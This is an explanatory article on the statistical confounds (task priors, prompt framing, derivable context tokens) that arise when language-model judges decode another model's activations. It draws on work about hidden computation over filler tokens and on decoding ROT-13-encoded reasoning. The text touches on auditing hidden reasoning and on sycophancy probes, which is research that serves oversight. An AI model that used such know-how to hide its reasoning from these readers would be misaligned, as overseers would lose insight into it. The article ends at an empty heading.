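# Task priors and prompt wording as confounds when a language model judges another model's internal representations

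## How language models are used to read activations, and where a right answer can come from

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A large language model does arithmetic on very long lists of numbers, called activations, which people cannot read directly. One workaround is to convert the activations into something closer to text, give the result to a second language model, and ask it what the first model was computing. Researchers then count how often the second model's answers are right.

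The count of correct replies is hard to interpret because the second model has broad general knowledge, guesses well, and usually receives instructions that describe what to look for. A correct reply may therefore depend on the first model's activations entirely, slightly, or not at all. To tell these cases apart, researchers need control experiments that remove or alter one possible source of the answer and test whether the score falls.

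The *subject model* is the model whose activations are under study. The *hidden value* is the known intermediate result that the second model should recover.

### Activations, the residual stream and the logit lens

A language model splits text into tokens (words, fragments of words, digits, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes something from the vectors at the current and earlier positions and adds the result to the current vector. The running total is the *residual stream*, and its values at a given layer and position are the residuals. In DeepSeek V3, an open-weights model with 671 billion parameters, each residual consists of 7,168 numbers, and there is one for every token at each of about 60 layers. After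 the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by an output matrix to get a score for each of the roughly 129,000 tokens in its vocabulary. It then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

The *logit lens*, a technique from 2020, performs this last step early. It takes a residual from an intermediate layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the final normalisation and output matrix. The result is a ranking of the tokens the model favours at that point. The ranking often makes no sense in early layers, but it can be strikingly legible in later ones. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, trained a model to write out its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet. In the middle-to-late layers, the logit lens favoured the plain English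 word that the model was about to encipher, most strongly around layer 58.

The lens finds only what aligns with the vocabulary, so its rankings miss computations in attention patterns or in residual stream directions that match no token. It also produces far too much output. The activations at ten token positions in DeepSeek V3 contain over four million numbers, and applying the lens to the later half of the layers produces about three hundred rankings of the whole vocabulary. Most of the high-ranking tokens are punctuation, word fragments and near misses.

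### Judges, graders and verbalizers

A person could read such lists by hand, but not for thousands of examples, and a person who already suspects the answer tends to find it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives this risk of researcher bias as a reason to automate the reading. The study examines models given extra training on a narrow subject, such as risky financial advice. It subtracts the original model's activations from the retrained model's, converts the difference into tokens with the logit lens and a related tool, and passes the tokens to an agent running on GPT-5, which has to state what the extra training was about. For the financial model, the tokens included "stocks", "investments" and "high", and the agent described a bias towards speculative, high-return investing.

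The GPT-5 agent is a *judge*, a language model that receives evidence derived from activations and states what they encode. (Its evidence was not purely internal, since it also saw sample outputs and could send prompts to both models.) A second model, gpt-5-mini, is a *grader*, which only marks a finished answer. It compared the agent's description with the true training objective and scored it from 1 to 5; the financial description got a 5. Fang and Marks split the work in the same way. A small Llama model rewrote the logit-lens tokens as readable English, and a larger one scored the result against the true transcript.

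A grader is given the right answer, and when it errs, it marks too leniently or too harshly. A judge has to work out the answer itself, and it can reach the right one in ways that have little to do with the subject model.

A *verbalizer* takes activations directly as input, without an intermediate list of tokens. Anthropic trains verbalizers that it calls Activation Oracles. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens, and the researchers add the subject model's activation vectors to the oracle's residual stream at those positions. Then they ask a question in plain English. One subject model had learned to give hints about a word without stating it, and the researchers asked the oracle, "What is the secret word?" *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a verbalizer that writes a free-form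 description of an activation without being asked a question. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the verbalizer's training score depends on how well a partner model can rebuild the activation from that text alone.

Unlike a verbalizer, a judge works from a list of tokens that people can read. They can also delete entries or swap in another list and see how the answer changes.

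### Decoding a computation over dots

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) is the most fully worked example that uses a judge. It studies DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. Each model has to answer a question immediately, with no written reasoning, but the prompt contains meaningless filler (dots, a counting sequence or the alphabet) between the question and the answer. On one type of arithmetic problem, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rises from 31% without filler to 61% with it, though on another type it rises only from 21% to 24%. Some useful computation evidently happens over tokens that are uninformative to a human reader, and the paper's pipeline tries to recover it.

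Brauer and colleagues use four families of task, each with an intermediate step whose correct value they know:

- One-fact addition, such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" The hidden value is the age.
- Two-fact addition, such as the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon. There are two hidden values, 74 and 6.
- Letter position, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. The hidden value is the name of the city, or in other versions the name of a chemical element.
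- Systems of equations over nonsense variables. In one example a variable equals 50, the chain of steps runs 50, 100, 79, 158, 129, and the hidden value is the 79 in the middle. Here the subject model has no fact to look up and must compute everything from the prompt.

The pipeline first runs the subject model and records the residuals at every layer and filler position. It then applies the logit lens to layers 30 to 60, where the readings are more reliable. Each combination of layer and position is a cell, which holds a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

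Many of those probabilities are high in every example, whatever the question, because the prompt format is always the same. So the next step subtracts an average. For token *t* in example *e*, at layer *l* and position *p*, the score is

score(*e*, *t*, *l*, *p*) = P(*t* in example *e* at *l*, *p*) − mean of P(*t* at *l*, *p*) over all examples

If the dot has a probability of 40% in every example, its score is zero. If "carbon" has a probability of 20% in this example and 1% on average, its score is 0.19. The subtraction usually helps, but it can also lower accuracy. With ten dots as filler, it raised one judge's accuracy on two-fact addition from 73.8% to 82.4%. With a counting sequence as filler, digits are common in every example, so the subtraction suppresses them along with the noise. In that case, another judge's accuracy with ten guesses fell from 90.6% to 79.1%.

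The pipeline keeps the thirty best tokens in each cell, adds up each token's scores across all cells, and keeps the fifty tokens with the highest totals as the *evidence list*. Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts as judge, receiving the list with its scores and returning a best guess plus up to ten backups. Brauer and colleagues withhold the question and the subject model's answer from the judge because seeing them would make the task too easy, although a real auditor might well have both.

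For comparison, they also score the list without a judge, by checking whether the hidden value is among the top decoded tokens. This *direct match* counts only numbers when the hidden value is a number and only words when it is a word. The table shows *top-2 accuracy* with and without the judge, which is the share of examples in which the right answer is among the judge's first two guesses or the first two tokens.

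| Task | Subject model | Examples | Direct match | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 3,239 | 84.8% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| Two-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 1,460 | 35.2% | 51.1% | 82.3% |
| Two-fact addition | Kimi K2 | 2,082 | 74.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Letter position | DeepSeek V3 | 2,702 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter position | Kimi K2 | 2,997 | 62.4% | 83.9% | 90.2% |
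| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 1,824 | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

The headline result is therefore 82 to 94% with the best judge and 35 to 85% by direct match. The abstract reports this result for both models and all four tasks, but the decoding results for one-fact addition and for the equations cover only DeepSeek V3.

Top-2 accuracy is stricter on some tasks than on others. When a task has one hidden value, the judge gets two guesses at it. With a single guess on one-fact addition, Sonnet scores 83.7% and direct match scores 63.4%. On two-fact addition, both guesses have to be right. All these figures come from examples that the subject model answered correctly. That restriction makes little difference on two-fact addition, where Sonnet scored 83.6% on the questions DeepSeek V3 got wrong and 82.4% on those it got right, with the same ten-dot filler. It matters more on capital cities,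 where Sonnet's accuracy for Kimi K2 drops from 78.9% to 67.3%.

In the last column, Sonnet scores 47 points higher than direct match, a mechanical check of the same list, on two-fact addition with DeepSeek V3, but half a point higher on the equations. The addition lists contain something very useful to a language model that the equation lists lack.

### Four routes to 5 and 93

Brauer and colleagues print the start of one evidence list from an addition task, which shows what that something might be. Nine of its first ten entries follow (the omitted entry is a full stop).

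| Rank | Score | Token | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.275 | 硼 | Chinese for boron |
| 2 | 13.463 | Neptune | the planet, or the start of "neptunium" |
| 3 | 8.990 | filler | left over from the prompt format |
| 4 | 8.735 | 93 | atomic number of neptunium |
| 5 | 7.005 | 五号 | Chinese for "number five" |
| 6 | 6.122 | 5 | atomic number of boron |
| 7 | 4.818 | Np | chemical symbol of neptunium |
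| 8 | 4.384 | Californ | the start of "California" or "californium" |
| 9 | 3.987 | uranium | the element next to neptunium |

They do not print the question behind the list, but the tokens make it fairly safe to infer that it asked for the sum of the atomic numbers of boron and neptunium. Even the eighth entry fits, since 5 plus 93 is 98, and element 98 is californium. That entry could be a trace of the sum, or just another neighbour of neptunium in the periodic table.

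Suppose a judge reads this list and replies "5 and 93". On the inferred question that is correct. But how did it get there?

It may have copied the numbers. Both are in the list, and no other digits come before them, so direct match would probably have succeeded too. A reply obtained this way is good evidence that the residuals at the filler positions held the two values in decodable form. It doesn't establish that the subject model used them, because a value can be in the residual stream without affecting the output. Brauer and colleagues have evidence of use that doesn't depend on a judge. They took pairs of two-fact questions that shared one element, and copied the subject model's stored internal state at the filler positions from its run on one question (the donor) into its run on the other. With fifty dots, the donor question's answer rose from rank 88 to rank 18 among the candidates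 for the next token. Copying only the 12 positions where the logit lens had found the first number raised it 65 places, and copying only the other 41 raised it 12. The subject model switched to the donor's answer in only 7.4% of pairs, so the filler content doesn't fully determine the answer, but the rise in rank makes it hard to argue that the values were present but unused.

If "93", "5" and the Chinese "number five" were deleted from the list, the Chinese word for boron and "Np" would remain. These are *context tokens*, which are related to the hidden value but are not the value itself. A judge that knows the periodic table can convert them to 5 and 93. If the judge works this way, its right answer would not show that the subject model had retrieved the atomic numbers. The question presumably named both elements, so their names in the residual stream would show only that the subject model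 had processed its input, and the judge would have converted the elements to numbers itself. Sums allow a similar shortcut, since a judge that sees 93 and 98 can subtract to get 5.

Context tokens can also help the judge select a number that was already in the activations. A list of fifty tokens may contain a dozen numbers, and the judge may pick the 5 because the list also contains the word for boron. Brauer and colleagues hold that this is what happens, and test it by editing the lists. The table of accuracies can't show whether the judge uses the words to select numbers or to derive them. Lists from the equations contain no helpful words, and the judge gains almost nothing on them, as expected under either explanation.

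The same doubt applies to verbalizers, where it is harder to resolve. Anthropic gives the example of a subject model that represents several facts about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle might infer this from the facts and report it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) raises the related possibility that a verbalizer in effect reconstructs the input text from the activations and answers from that text.

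A judge may also be right because the task has few likely answers. The *task-level prior* is what one can guess from the kind of task alone, before looking at any evidence from the example. It is strongest for yes/no questions like "Does this text express a positive sentiment?", which Anthropic uses in training its oracles. If the answers are evenly split, random guessing gets half of them right. When a score comes from the prior, it undermines the most basic claim, that the activations contributed anything. Two exact atomic numbers are much harder to guess by luck, but a judge that never sees the question can still infer what kind of question it was. "Uranium" and "Np" suggest chemistry, and chemistry suggests whole numbers up to 118, which leaves far fewer answers to guess from.

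The last possible source of a right answer is the judge's instructions. *Prompt framing* is whatever their wording reveals about the type, number or range of possible answers. Brauer and colleagues call their standard prompt neutral, and for the letter-position task it is fairly open, with a question about what person, place, object or concept the subject model had in mind. For two-fact addition, the prompt mentions a calculation and specifies two numbers as the answer, which rules out a word or a single hidden value. Brauer and colleagues recognize that "a task-level prior or the prompt framing" could explain the scores, and they check for this by giving the judge lists from the wrong examples. That check addresses whether the list matters at all. The pipeline produces its fifty tokens without labels or training, but someone who knew the task wrote the request for two numbers. This help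 from the prompt weakens the broader claim that an auditor could use the method to find out what a model is computing without any prior idea of it.

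## How well a judge could do by guessing

Let the task-level prior, p(*y*), be the share of examples whose hidden value is *y*, given the kind of task and whatever the prompt reveals about it. In a yes/no test where 90% of the answers are yes, p(yes) is 0.9. A judge without evidence does best by giving the most common answer every time. Its score, max p(*y*), is the *blind maximum*, which is 90% in this example. If the scoring allows K guesses, the judge does best by naming the K most common answers, and the blind maximum is the sum of their p(*y*) values.

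This is a ceiling, and a real judge would usually fall short of it, since nobody tells it the frequencies.

Prompt framing matters because it changes which p(*y*) applies. The letter-position task of Brauer and colleagues has 285 questions on 95 chemical elements, three per element, and 362 questions on capital cities. If the judge has to allow for both kinds, naming the same element every time is right on 3 of the 647 questions, or 0.46%. If the prompt asks for a chemical element, the same guess is right on 3 of 285, or 1.05%. Naming the answer type in the prompt therefore more than doubles the best accuracy a judge can get by guessing, though both figures are very low.

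### What a shuffled score measures

In the shuffled control, the judge reads another example's evidence list while the scoring uses the original example's answer. Let q(*y*) be how often the judge answers *y* across all the lists. If the lists go to examples at random, the guess and the right answer are independent, so the expected score is

shuffled score = Σ q(*y*) p(*y*)

This is a collision probability, the chance that a random guess of the judge's and a random true answer turn out to be the same value. It can never exceed the blind maximum. The proof takes one line, because no p(*y*) is larger than max p(*y*):

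Σ q(*y*) p(*y*) ≤ max p(*y*) × Σ q(*y*) ≤ max p(*y*)

The last step holds because the q(*y*) add up to 1, or to less if the judge sometimes declines to answer. The argument for K guesses is similar. Each value is either among the K guesses or not, so its weight is at most 1, and the weights add up to at most K. The total is therefore largest when the K most common answers each have weight 1.

So a shuffled score can understate what guessing could achieve, sometimes by a lot. In the yes/no test, a judge that reads every list perfectly scores 100% with the right lists. With shuffled lists, it answers yes 90% of the time and no 10% of the time, regardless of the correct answer, and scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. A judge that ignores the lists and always answers yes scores 90%. Using 82% as the guessing level would therefore be eight points too low, because the first judge is still following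 the lists it was given, even though they are the wrong ones.

The gap matters most for judges that read some lists and guess on others. Suppose half the lists are clear and half are noise, and the judge reads the clear ones perfectly and answers yes to the rest. It scores 95% on the real lists and 86% on shuffled ones, but 45 of the 95 points come from examples where the list contributed nothing.

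If a judge's guesses have the same distribution as the answers, its shuffled score sets an upper limit on the blind maximum. The shuffled score is then Σ p(*y*)², which is at least the square of the largest p(*y*), so the blind maximum is at most the square root of the shuffled score. A shuffled score of 82% caps the blind maximum at 90.6%, and a shuffled score of 1% caps it at 10%. Without that match between guesses and answers, there is no cap. In the 90/10 test, a judge that never said yes could score as low as zero under shuffling, while a constant yes would still get 90%.

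The shuffled score is sometimes low by construction. Each of the 362 capital-city questions asks about a different country or region, and a shuffled list always comes from a different question. A judge that reads the list perfectly therefore scores almost zero, getting an answer right only when two places share a capital, as two Indian states share Chandigarh. A score near zero confirms that the judge follows the list. The size of the answer pool is a better argument against guessing on this task, because the best constant guess would be right less than 1% of the time.

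### Guessing two elements at once

Two-fact addition is harder to guess than the other tasks because it has two hidden values. Brauer and colleagues draw on elements 1 to 100 and set ten aside for the worked examples in the prompt, which leaves 90 elements and 90 × 89 / 2 = 4,005 pairs of different elements. Ten guessed numbers contain 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, so if every pair is equally likely, the chance that they include both addends is 45/4,005, or about 1.1%. If only two guesses count, the chance is 1 in 4,005.

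Even this assumes that the guesser knows which ten elements are missing. A guesser that spreads its guesses over all numbers from 1 to 100 gets 45/4,950, or 0.9%, and one that allows for all 118 known elements gets 0.65%. A judge that has only the request for "two numbers" would also have to work out that they are atomic numbers.

The equal-likelihood assumption is less safe than it looks, because the main results cover only questions that the subject model answered correctly. If the model does better on some elements than others, these are over-represented in what remains. By Bayes' rule,

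p(*y* | correct) = p(*y*) × P(correct | *y*) / P(correct)

Suppose a yes/no test is evenly split, and the subject model correctly answers 90% of the yes questions and 50% of the no questions. Among the examples it gets right, 64% have the answer yes. If only those examples are kept, a judge can score 64% by always guessing yes, up from 50% on the full test.

The filter can raise the probability of any answer by at most a factor of 1/P(correct), because P(correct | *y*) can't exceed 1. For the element pairs, DeepSeek V3 answered 244 of 1,000 questions correctly with ten dots as filler, so the largest possible factor is about 4.1.

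| Numbers counted | Pairs covered | Chance, all pairs equally likely | Ceiling after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.025% | 0.10% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.075% | 0.31% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.25% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 45 | 1.1% | 4.6% |

The last column is very pessimistic, since it holds only if the subject model is right every time on exactly the pairs the judge favours. Sonnet's actual scores under this condition were 82.4% with two numbers and 93.0% with ten, and blind guessing can't come close to either, whatever effect the filter had.

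### Repeated tries, chance adjustment and zero hits

Chance levels rise quickly when a method gets several tries and any hit counts. If each try succeeds by luck with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one hit in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each try has a *p* = 5% chance of success, 32 independent tries succeed at least once 81% of the time. Li and colleagues point out that this is a concern for Patchscopes, a verbalizer whose output at any layer can count as the answer. Tries are rarely exactly independent. The chance over *n* tries stays at *p* if every try returns the same guess, and can reach *n* × *p*, up to a limit of 1, if the guesses never repeat. For example, ten independent random draws from 90 elements include a given element 10.6% of the time, and ten draws without repeats include it 11.1% of the time.

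One can also require agreement between tries, which doesn't inflate chance in this way. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, sampled ten answers per item from an oracle that had to name a secret word. Without a filter, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only items on which at least 80% of the samples agreed, precision rose to 94.3%, with 19.4% of the items left. This filter helps guard against random invention, but it doesn't exclude the task-level prior, because a judge that always answers yes agrees with itself perfectly. Keeping only a fifth of the items can also change p(*y*) by a factor of up to about five, just as selecting correct answers can change it.

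To compare tests with different chance levels, researchers often rescale accuracy. With accuracy *a* and chance level *c*, the usual chance-adjusted score is

(*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

The adjusted score is 0 at chance, 1 for a perfect score and negative below chance. The judge that could read half of its lists in the 90/10 test scored 95%. Setting *c* to the blind maximum of 90% gives an adjusted score of 0.5, which matches the share of lists it could read. Using its shuffled score of 86% gives 0.64, and using 50% because the question is yes/no gives 0.9. A poor estimate of chance therefore makes the adjusted score misleading. The choice of *c* hardly matters on the two-element task, where even the ceiling of 4.6% only lowers Sonnet's 93.0% to 92.7%.

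Bauer and colleagues report chance-adjusted scores on their benchmark of Activation Oracles. Changes to the training raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.435. If they used the usual formula for chance adjustment, the improved oracle's average is still less than halfway from chance to a perfect score.

Accuracy can also be at chance even when the activations contribute something. Oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50. But when Bauer and colleagues measured how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No", its AUC was 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a random example whose answer is yes gets a higher score than a random example whose answer is no. A constant answer has an AUC of 0.5 however uneven the split, so always saying yes gains nothing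 in the 90/10 test. Calculating a judge's AUC this way requires graded scores as well as its verdicts.

Then there is the matter of zero hits. With shuffled lists, Haiku's ten numbers contained both addends in none of 244 trials. Zero observed hits doesn't mean a zero rate. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate *r* at which a run of 244 misses would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − *r*)^244 = 0.05, so *r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/244) ≈ 1.2%

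The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Random guessing with ten numbers has a hit rate of about 1.1%, just below it. In 244 trials, such guessing would produce 2.7 hits on average, and none at all about 6% of the time. Zero hits is therefore compatible with random guessing, and also with a judge that never hits because it faithfully follows the wrong lists. Lowering the bound to 1 in 4,005, the chance of a hit when guessing with two numbers, would take about 12,000 trials without a hit.

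### Usable information

A hit rate counts a correct yes in the 90/10 test and a correct pair of atomic numbers as equal successes. The entropy of the answers, −Σ p(*y*) log₂ p(*y*), puts the two tests on a common scale by measuring their average uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. It is 0.47 bits for the 90/10 test and 12.0 bits for 4,005 equally likely pairs. Evidence can't remove more uncertainty than there was, so even with a perfect score on the yes/no test, the judge got at most about half a bit per example from the activations.

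Shannon's mutual information measures how far the entropy of *Y* falls once an observer knows *X*. It assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, which makes it a poor measure of activations. The subject model computes its activations from the input text, so they can't contain more Shannon information about the answer than the text does. Reversibly scrambling the activations doesn't change how much they contain. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a code that assigns a unique integer to every sentence. The code has the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as a language model's activations do, but it is much less useful.

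Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the unlimited observer with a limited one. They define a *predictive family* V, the set of functions that the observer is able to use. Each function *f* takes either the evidence *x* or a blank ∅ and returns a probability for every possible answer. The remaining uncertainty is the smallest average loss that any function in the family achieves:

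H_V(*Y* | *X*) = min over *f* in V of the average of −log *f*[*x*](*y*)

H_V(*Y*) = min over *f* in V of the average of −log *f*[∅](*y*)

(Strictly, each minimum is an infimum.) *Usable information* is the difference:

I_V(*X* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y* | *X*)

If V contains every function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can create usable information. For example, a reader without the key can learn almost nothing about the sender's plans from an encrypted message but a great deal from the decrypted one, although both contain the same Shannon information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about neural networks, where activations may contain a property in a form too tangled for a simple reader to extract much of it.

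Xu and colleagues prove that usable information is never negative and is zero when the evidence and answer are independent. Both results depend on a condition they call optional ignorance, which means the observer can always disregard the evidence. If a function in the family can output some distribution, the family must also contain a function that outputs that distribution regardless of the evidence.

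A judge with a fixed prompt is a single function, and it may not ignore useless evidence. Suppose the perfect reader in the 90/10 test puts 99% on whatever answer its list indicates. Shuffled lists have zero usable information because they are independent of the answers. But this reader's average loss on them is 1.21 bits, against 0.47 for someone who ignores the lists and uses only the frequencies. Following the lists therefore increases its loss by 0.74 bits per example, which reflects the same harm as the drop in accuracy from 90% to 82%. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a pointwise version of usable information, which can be negative on a single example when a model would predict better by ignoring its input. If the right answer is yes and the shuffled list indicates no, the reader's loss is 6.5 bits higher than it would be with no list.

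One could still use a real judge to put a lower limit on usable information. The limit is the entropy of the answers minus the judge's average loss with the real lists. It holds if V includes the judge and a constant guess at the true frequencies, because the best function in V does no worse than the judge. Calculating it requires the judge to give a probability for every possible answer. The prompt of Brauer and colleagues asks for a ranked set of backups and a confidence between 0 and 1, which isn't enough.

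### Conditioning on what the observer already has

Usable information measures how much the evidence helps compared with having no evidence. Often it is more interesting to compare the evidence with a simple baseline, such as the input text. Hewitt and colleagues show that scoring the activations and the baseline separately, then subtracting, can mislead. Suppose a network's activations contain a word's part of speech only when the word itself is ambiguous, as with "record", which can be a noun or a verb. Most words aren't ambiguous, so a classifier that sees only the word beats one that sees only the activations. Subtracting the word's score from the activations' score then gives a negative result, even though the activations contain exactly the information the word lacks.

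Their remedy is to give the observer the baseline *B* both times:

I_V(*X* → *Y* | *B*) = H_V(*Y* | *B*) − H_V(*Y* | *B*, *X*)

The conditional measure compares the losses of two classifiers, one trained on the baseline joined to the activations and the other on the baseline joined to a row of zeros. The difference measures only what the activations add to the baseline. On ELMo, an older language model with two layers that take context into account, simple subtraction gives 0.20 bits about the part of speech in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. The conditional measure gives 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline between layers was therefore a loss of information that the word itself already supplies.

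When *B* is the input text, conditional usable information is close to what Li and colleagues call privileged information, which is what one can learn by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting it. This is the right quantity for finding out whether one can learn more by reading activations than by reading the question.

### Stored or derivable

Neither measure can settle whether the subject model computed the answer. Let *L* be the evidence list and *C* the context tokens in it, such as the names of two elements. Suppose the hidden value is a function of the context tokens, *Y* = g(*C*), and the judge knows g, which here is the periodic table. In formal terms, V contains a function that picks *C* out of the list, applies g and puts all its probability on the result. Then

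H_V(*Y* | *L*) = 0, so I_V(*L* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*)

The usable information is at its maximum, and the derivation doesn't require the list to contain the atomic numbers. A list with only "boron" and "neptunium" scores 12.0 bits, the same as one that also has "5" and "93".

Conditioning on the context tokens doesn't help, because H_V(*Y* | *C*) is already zero, so I_V(*L* → *Y* | *C*) is zero for both lists. Conditioning on the question fails in the same way, because a judge that knows the periodic table can answer from the text. The activations then add nothing for this judge, even if the subject model did retrieve both numbers and use them. Neither a high unconditional value nor a conditional value of zero therefore shows whether the model computed the answer. According to Li and colleagues, a test that can be passed by reading the text alone can show whether processing has removed information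 about the input, but not whether the subject model has added knowledge of its own.

The function g can be arithmetic as well as a table of facts. In the system of equations, the step after the hidden value multiplies it by 2 or 3, and the result is among the top five numbers in 86% of the lists. A judge that knew how the problems were built could divide that result to get the hidden value. The shortcut would add little here, because the hidden value itself is usually near the top of those lists, but a high score wouldn't show whether the judge had used the shortcut.

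The theory doesn't distinguish between computation done by the subject model and computation done by the observer. With a weak observer, an increase in usable information from the text to the activations measures the computation the subject model has done. If the observer can do the same computation, the increase disappears, because the text was already enough. One solution is to use a weak observer like direct match, which can't turn "boron" into 5, but it misses numbers further down the list that a better observer would find. The other is to keep the capable judge and choose a task whose g the subject model has learned and the judge hasn't.

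## Experiments that change the wording of the judge's prompt

Researchers can test a judge by keeping its evidence list fixed and rewriting its instructions. This measures how much of a score depends on what they told the judge to look for.

### Hints in a neutral prompt

Brauer and colleagues call their standard prompt neutral because it doesn't name the subject of the question. It is still a generous prompt. On two-fact addition, the judge learns that:

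- the answer is exactly two numbers, with whole numbers as backups
- the subject model was doing a calculation
- it had not yet reached its final answer, so the judge should not report the sum
- words such as "Filler" and "Answer" come from the prompt format and don't matter
- Chinese tokens may be meaningful, because the subject model's training data included Chinese.

The advice about format words and Chinese helps the judge interpret the evidence. Without it, a judge reading the list for boron and neptunium might mistake "filler" for a clue and dismiss the Chinese word for boron as noise. The advice doesn't make any answer easier to guess without seeing the list, so the blind maximum doesn't change.

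The request for two numbers tells the judge which tokens could be answers, and it also shrinks the set of answers from which a judge without a list would guess. The remark about the final answer helps to rule out the exact sum, which is a strong competing answer. With 25 dots as filler, when neither addend was among DeepSeek V3's top two numbers, the exact sum was among them 41% of the time.

Direct match is a useful comparison because it has some of this help built in, since it too looks only for numbers here. When Brauer and colleagues cut the lists down to their numbers, Sonnet scored 36.4% on DeepSeek V3 under the neutral prompt, and direct match scored 35.2%. So the prompt's hints added almost nothing on their own. If they contribute to Sonnet's 82.3% on the full lists, they do so by helping it use the words.

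The neutral prompt for the letter-position task contains a much more open question, about what "specific thing" the subject model had in mind. It doesn't mention letters or spelling, and it still refers to a calculation, which is a slightly misleading description of recalling a city and picking out a letter. The task-specific versions replace the open question with "What city was the model thinking about?" or the same question about a chemical element.

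Brauer and colleagues report the comparison between prompts only for letter position. They don't report one for addition, such as a test with a prompt that doesn't reveal that the answer is numerical. Sonnet's score on two-fact addition is therefore weak evidence of how well an auditor would do without knowing whether to look for numbers, names or something else.

### Naming the answer type

The table shows how often the judge's first guess was right under the neutral prompt and under the prompt that named the answer type. All figures come from runs with ten dots as filler. The last column is explained below.

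| Hidden value | Subject model | Judge | Real lists, neutral → named | Shuffled lists, neutral → named | Difference in gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | DeepSeek V3 | Haiku | 64.2% → 83.5% | 0.5% → 0.0% | 19.8 |
| Capital | DeepSeek V3 | Sonnet | 69.3% → 87.6% | 0.5% → 0.0% | 18.8 |
| Capital | Kimi K2 | Haiku | 63.6% → 77.0% | 0.0% → 0.4% | 13.0 |
| Capital | Kimi K2 | Sonnet | 62.1% → 84.3% | 0.4% → 0.4% | 22.2 |
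| Element | DeepSeek V3 | Haiku | 81.4% → 83.9% | 0.4% → 0.4% | 2.5 |
| Element | DeepSeek V3 | Sonnet | 86.4% → 85.6% | 0.4% → 0.4% | −0.8 |
| Element | Kimi K2 | Haiku | 86.1% → 87.3% | 0.8% → 1.3% | 0.7 |
| Element | Kimi K2 | Sonnet | 88.6% → 88.6% | 1.3% → 1.3% | 0.0 |

On capitals, a single word in the prompt makes a difference of 13 to 22 points on the first guess. Brauer and colleagues give smaller figures in their text, up to 11 points for Sonnet and 13 for Haiku, because they count the first two guesses. When the ten dots were replaced with 25 or 50 dots, or with a counting sequence of 10 or 25, the first-guess gain on DeepSeek V3's capitals was still between 11 and 18 points for both judges.

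The last column of the table is a difference of differences:

(real, named − real, neutral) − (shuffled, named − shuffled, neutral)

For Haiku on DeepSeek V3's capitals, this is (83.5 − 64.2) − (0.0 − 0.5) = 19.8 points. A judge can gain from the word "city" in two ways. It may find the right city in lists it had misread, or it may guess cities when it can't read the list. The shuffled control uses the same lists and only changes which answer each one is scored against, so a judge that guesses on unreadable lists will guess just as often in the shuffled condition and be right about as often. Subtracting the shuffled gain therefore removes the gain from guessing and leaves the part that depends on having the right list.

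The shuffled scores leave almost nothing to subtract from the gain of 19 points. A score of 0.5% is one hit in 218 examples, and the fall to 0.0% is the loss of that hit. With zero hits in 218, the true rate could still be as high as 1.4%, but that is far below the gain. The size of the answer pool also supports the conclusion that the word "city" helps the judge interpret the list far more than it helps the judge guess.

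The gain also shrinks as the judge gets more guesses. For Sonnet on Kimi K2's capitals, it is 22.2 points with one guess, 11.1 with two and 6.9 with ten. So the neutral judge often had the right city among its later guesses but put something else first. If the question is about the capital of Haryana, a judge that must say what "specific thing" the subject model had in mind could reasonably answer "Haryana" or "India". These answers may well be true of the subject model, and are wrong only because the researchers had chosen the city as the hidden value. Some of the judge's errors under the neutral prompt probably come from not knowing which answer the researchers wanted, rather than from failing to read the list.

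This would also explain why elements behave differently. The element questions give an atomic number and ask about a letter in the element's name, so the element is the obvious thing to report. Brauer and colleagues attribute Sonnet's lack of improvement to a ceiling. That fits its score of about 96% with two guesses, but with one guess it could still gain 11 to 14 points and doesn't improve. Its remaining errors are more likely to be wrong elements than answers of the wrong type, and the word "element" can't correct those.

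For elements, naming the type had a small effect on guessing when the judge had ten guesses. The shuffled score rose from 1.3% to 2.5% for both judges on DeepSeek V3, from 1.7% to 4.2% for Haiku on Kimi K2, and from 3.8% to 5.5% for Sonnet on Kimi K2. Each increase amounts to only three to six extra hits, so any one of them could be luck, but the score rose in all four cases. This makes sense because a judge told to look for an element can use all ten guesses on elements, and there are fewer than a hundred of them in the test. Sonnet's real score with ten guesses fell slightly, so its difference of differences is about −2 points on both subject models.

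### Interpreting a list or answering from it

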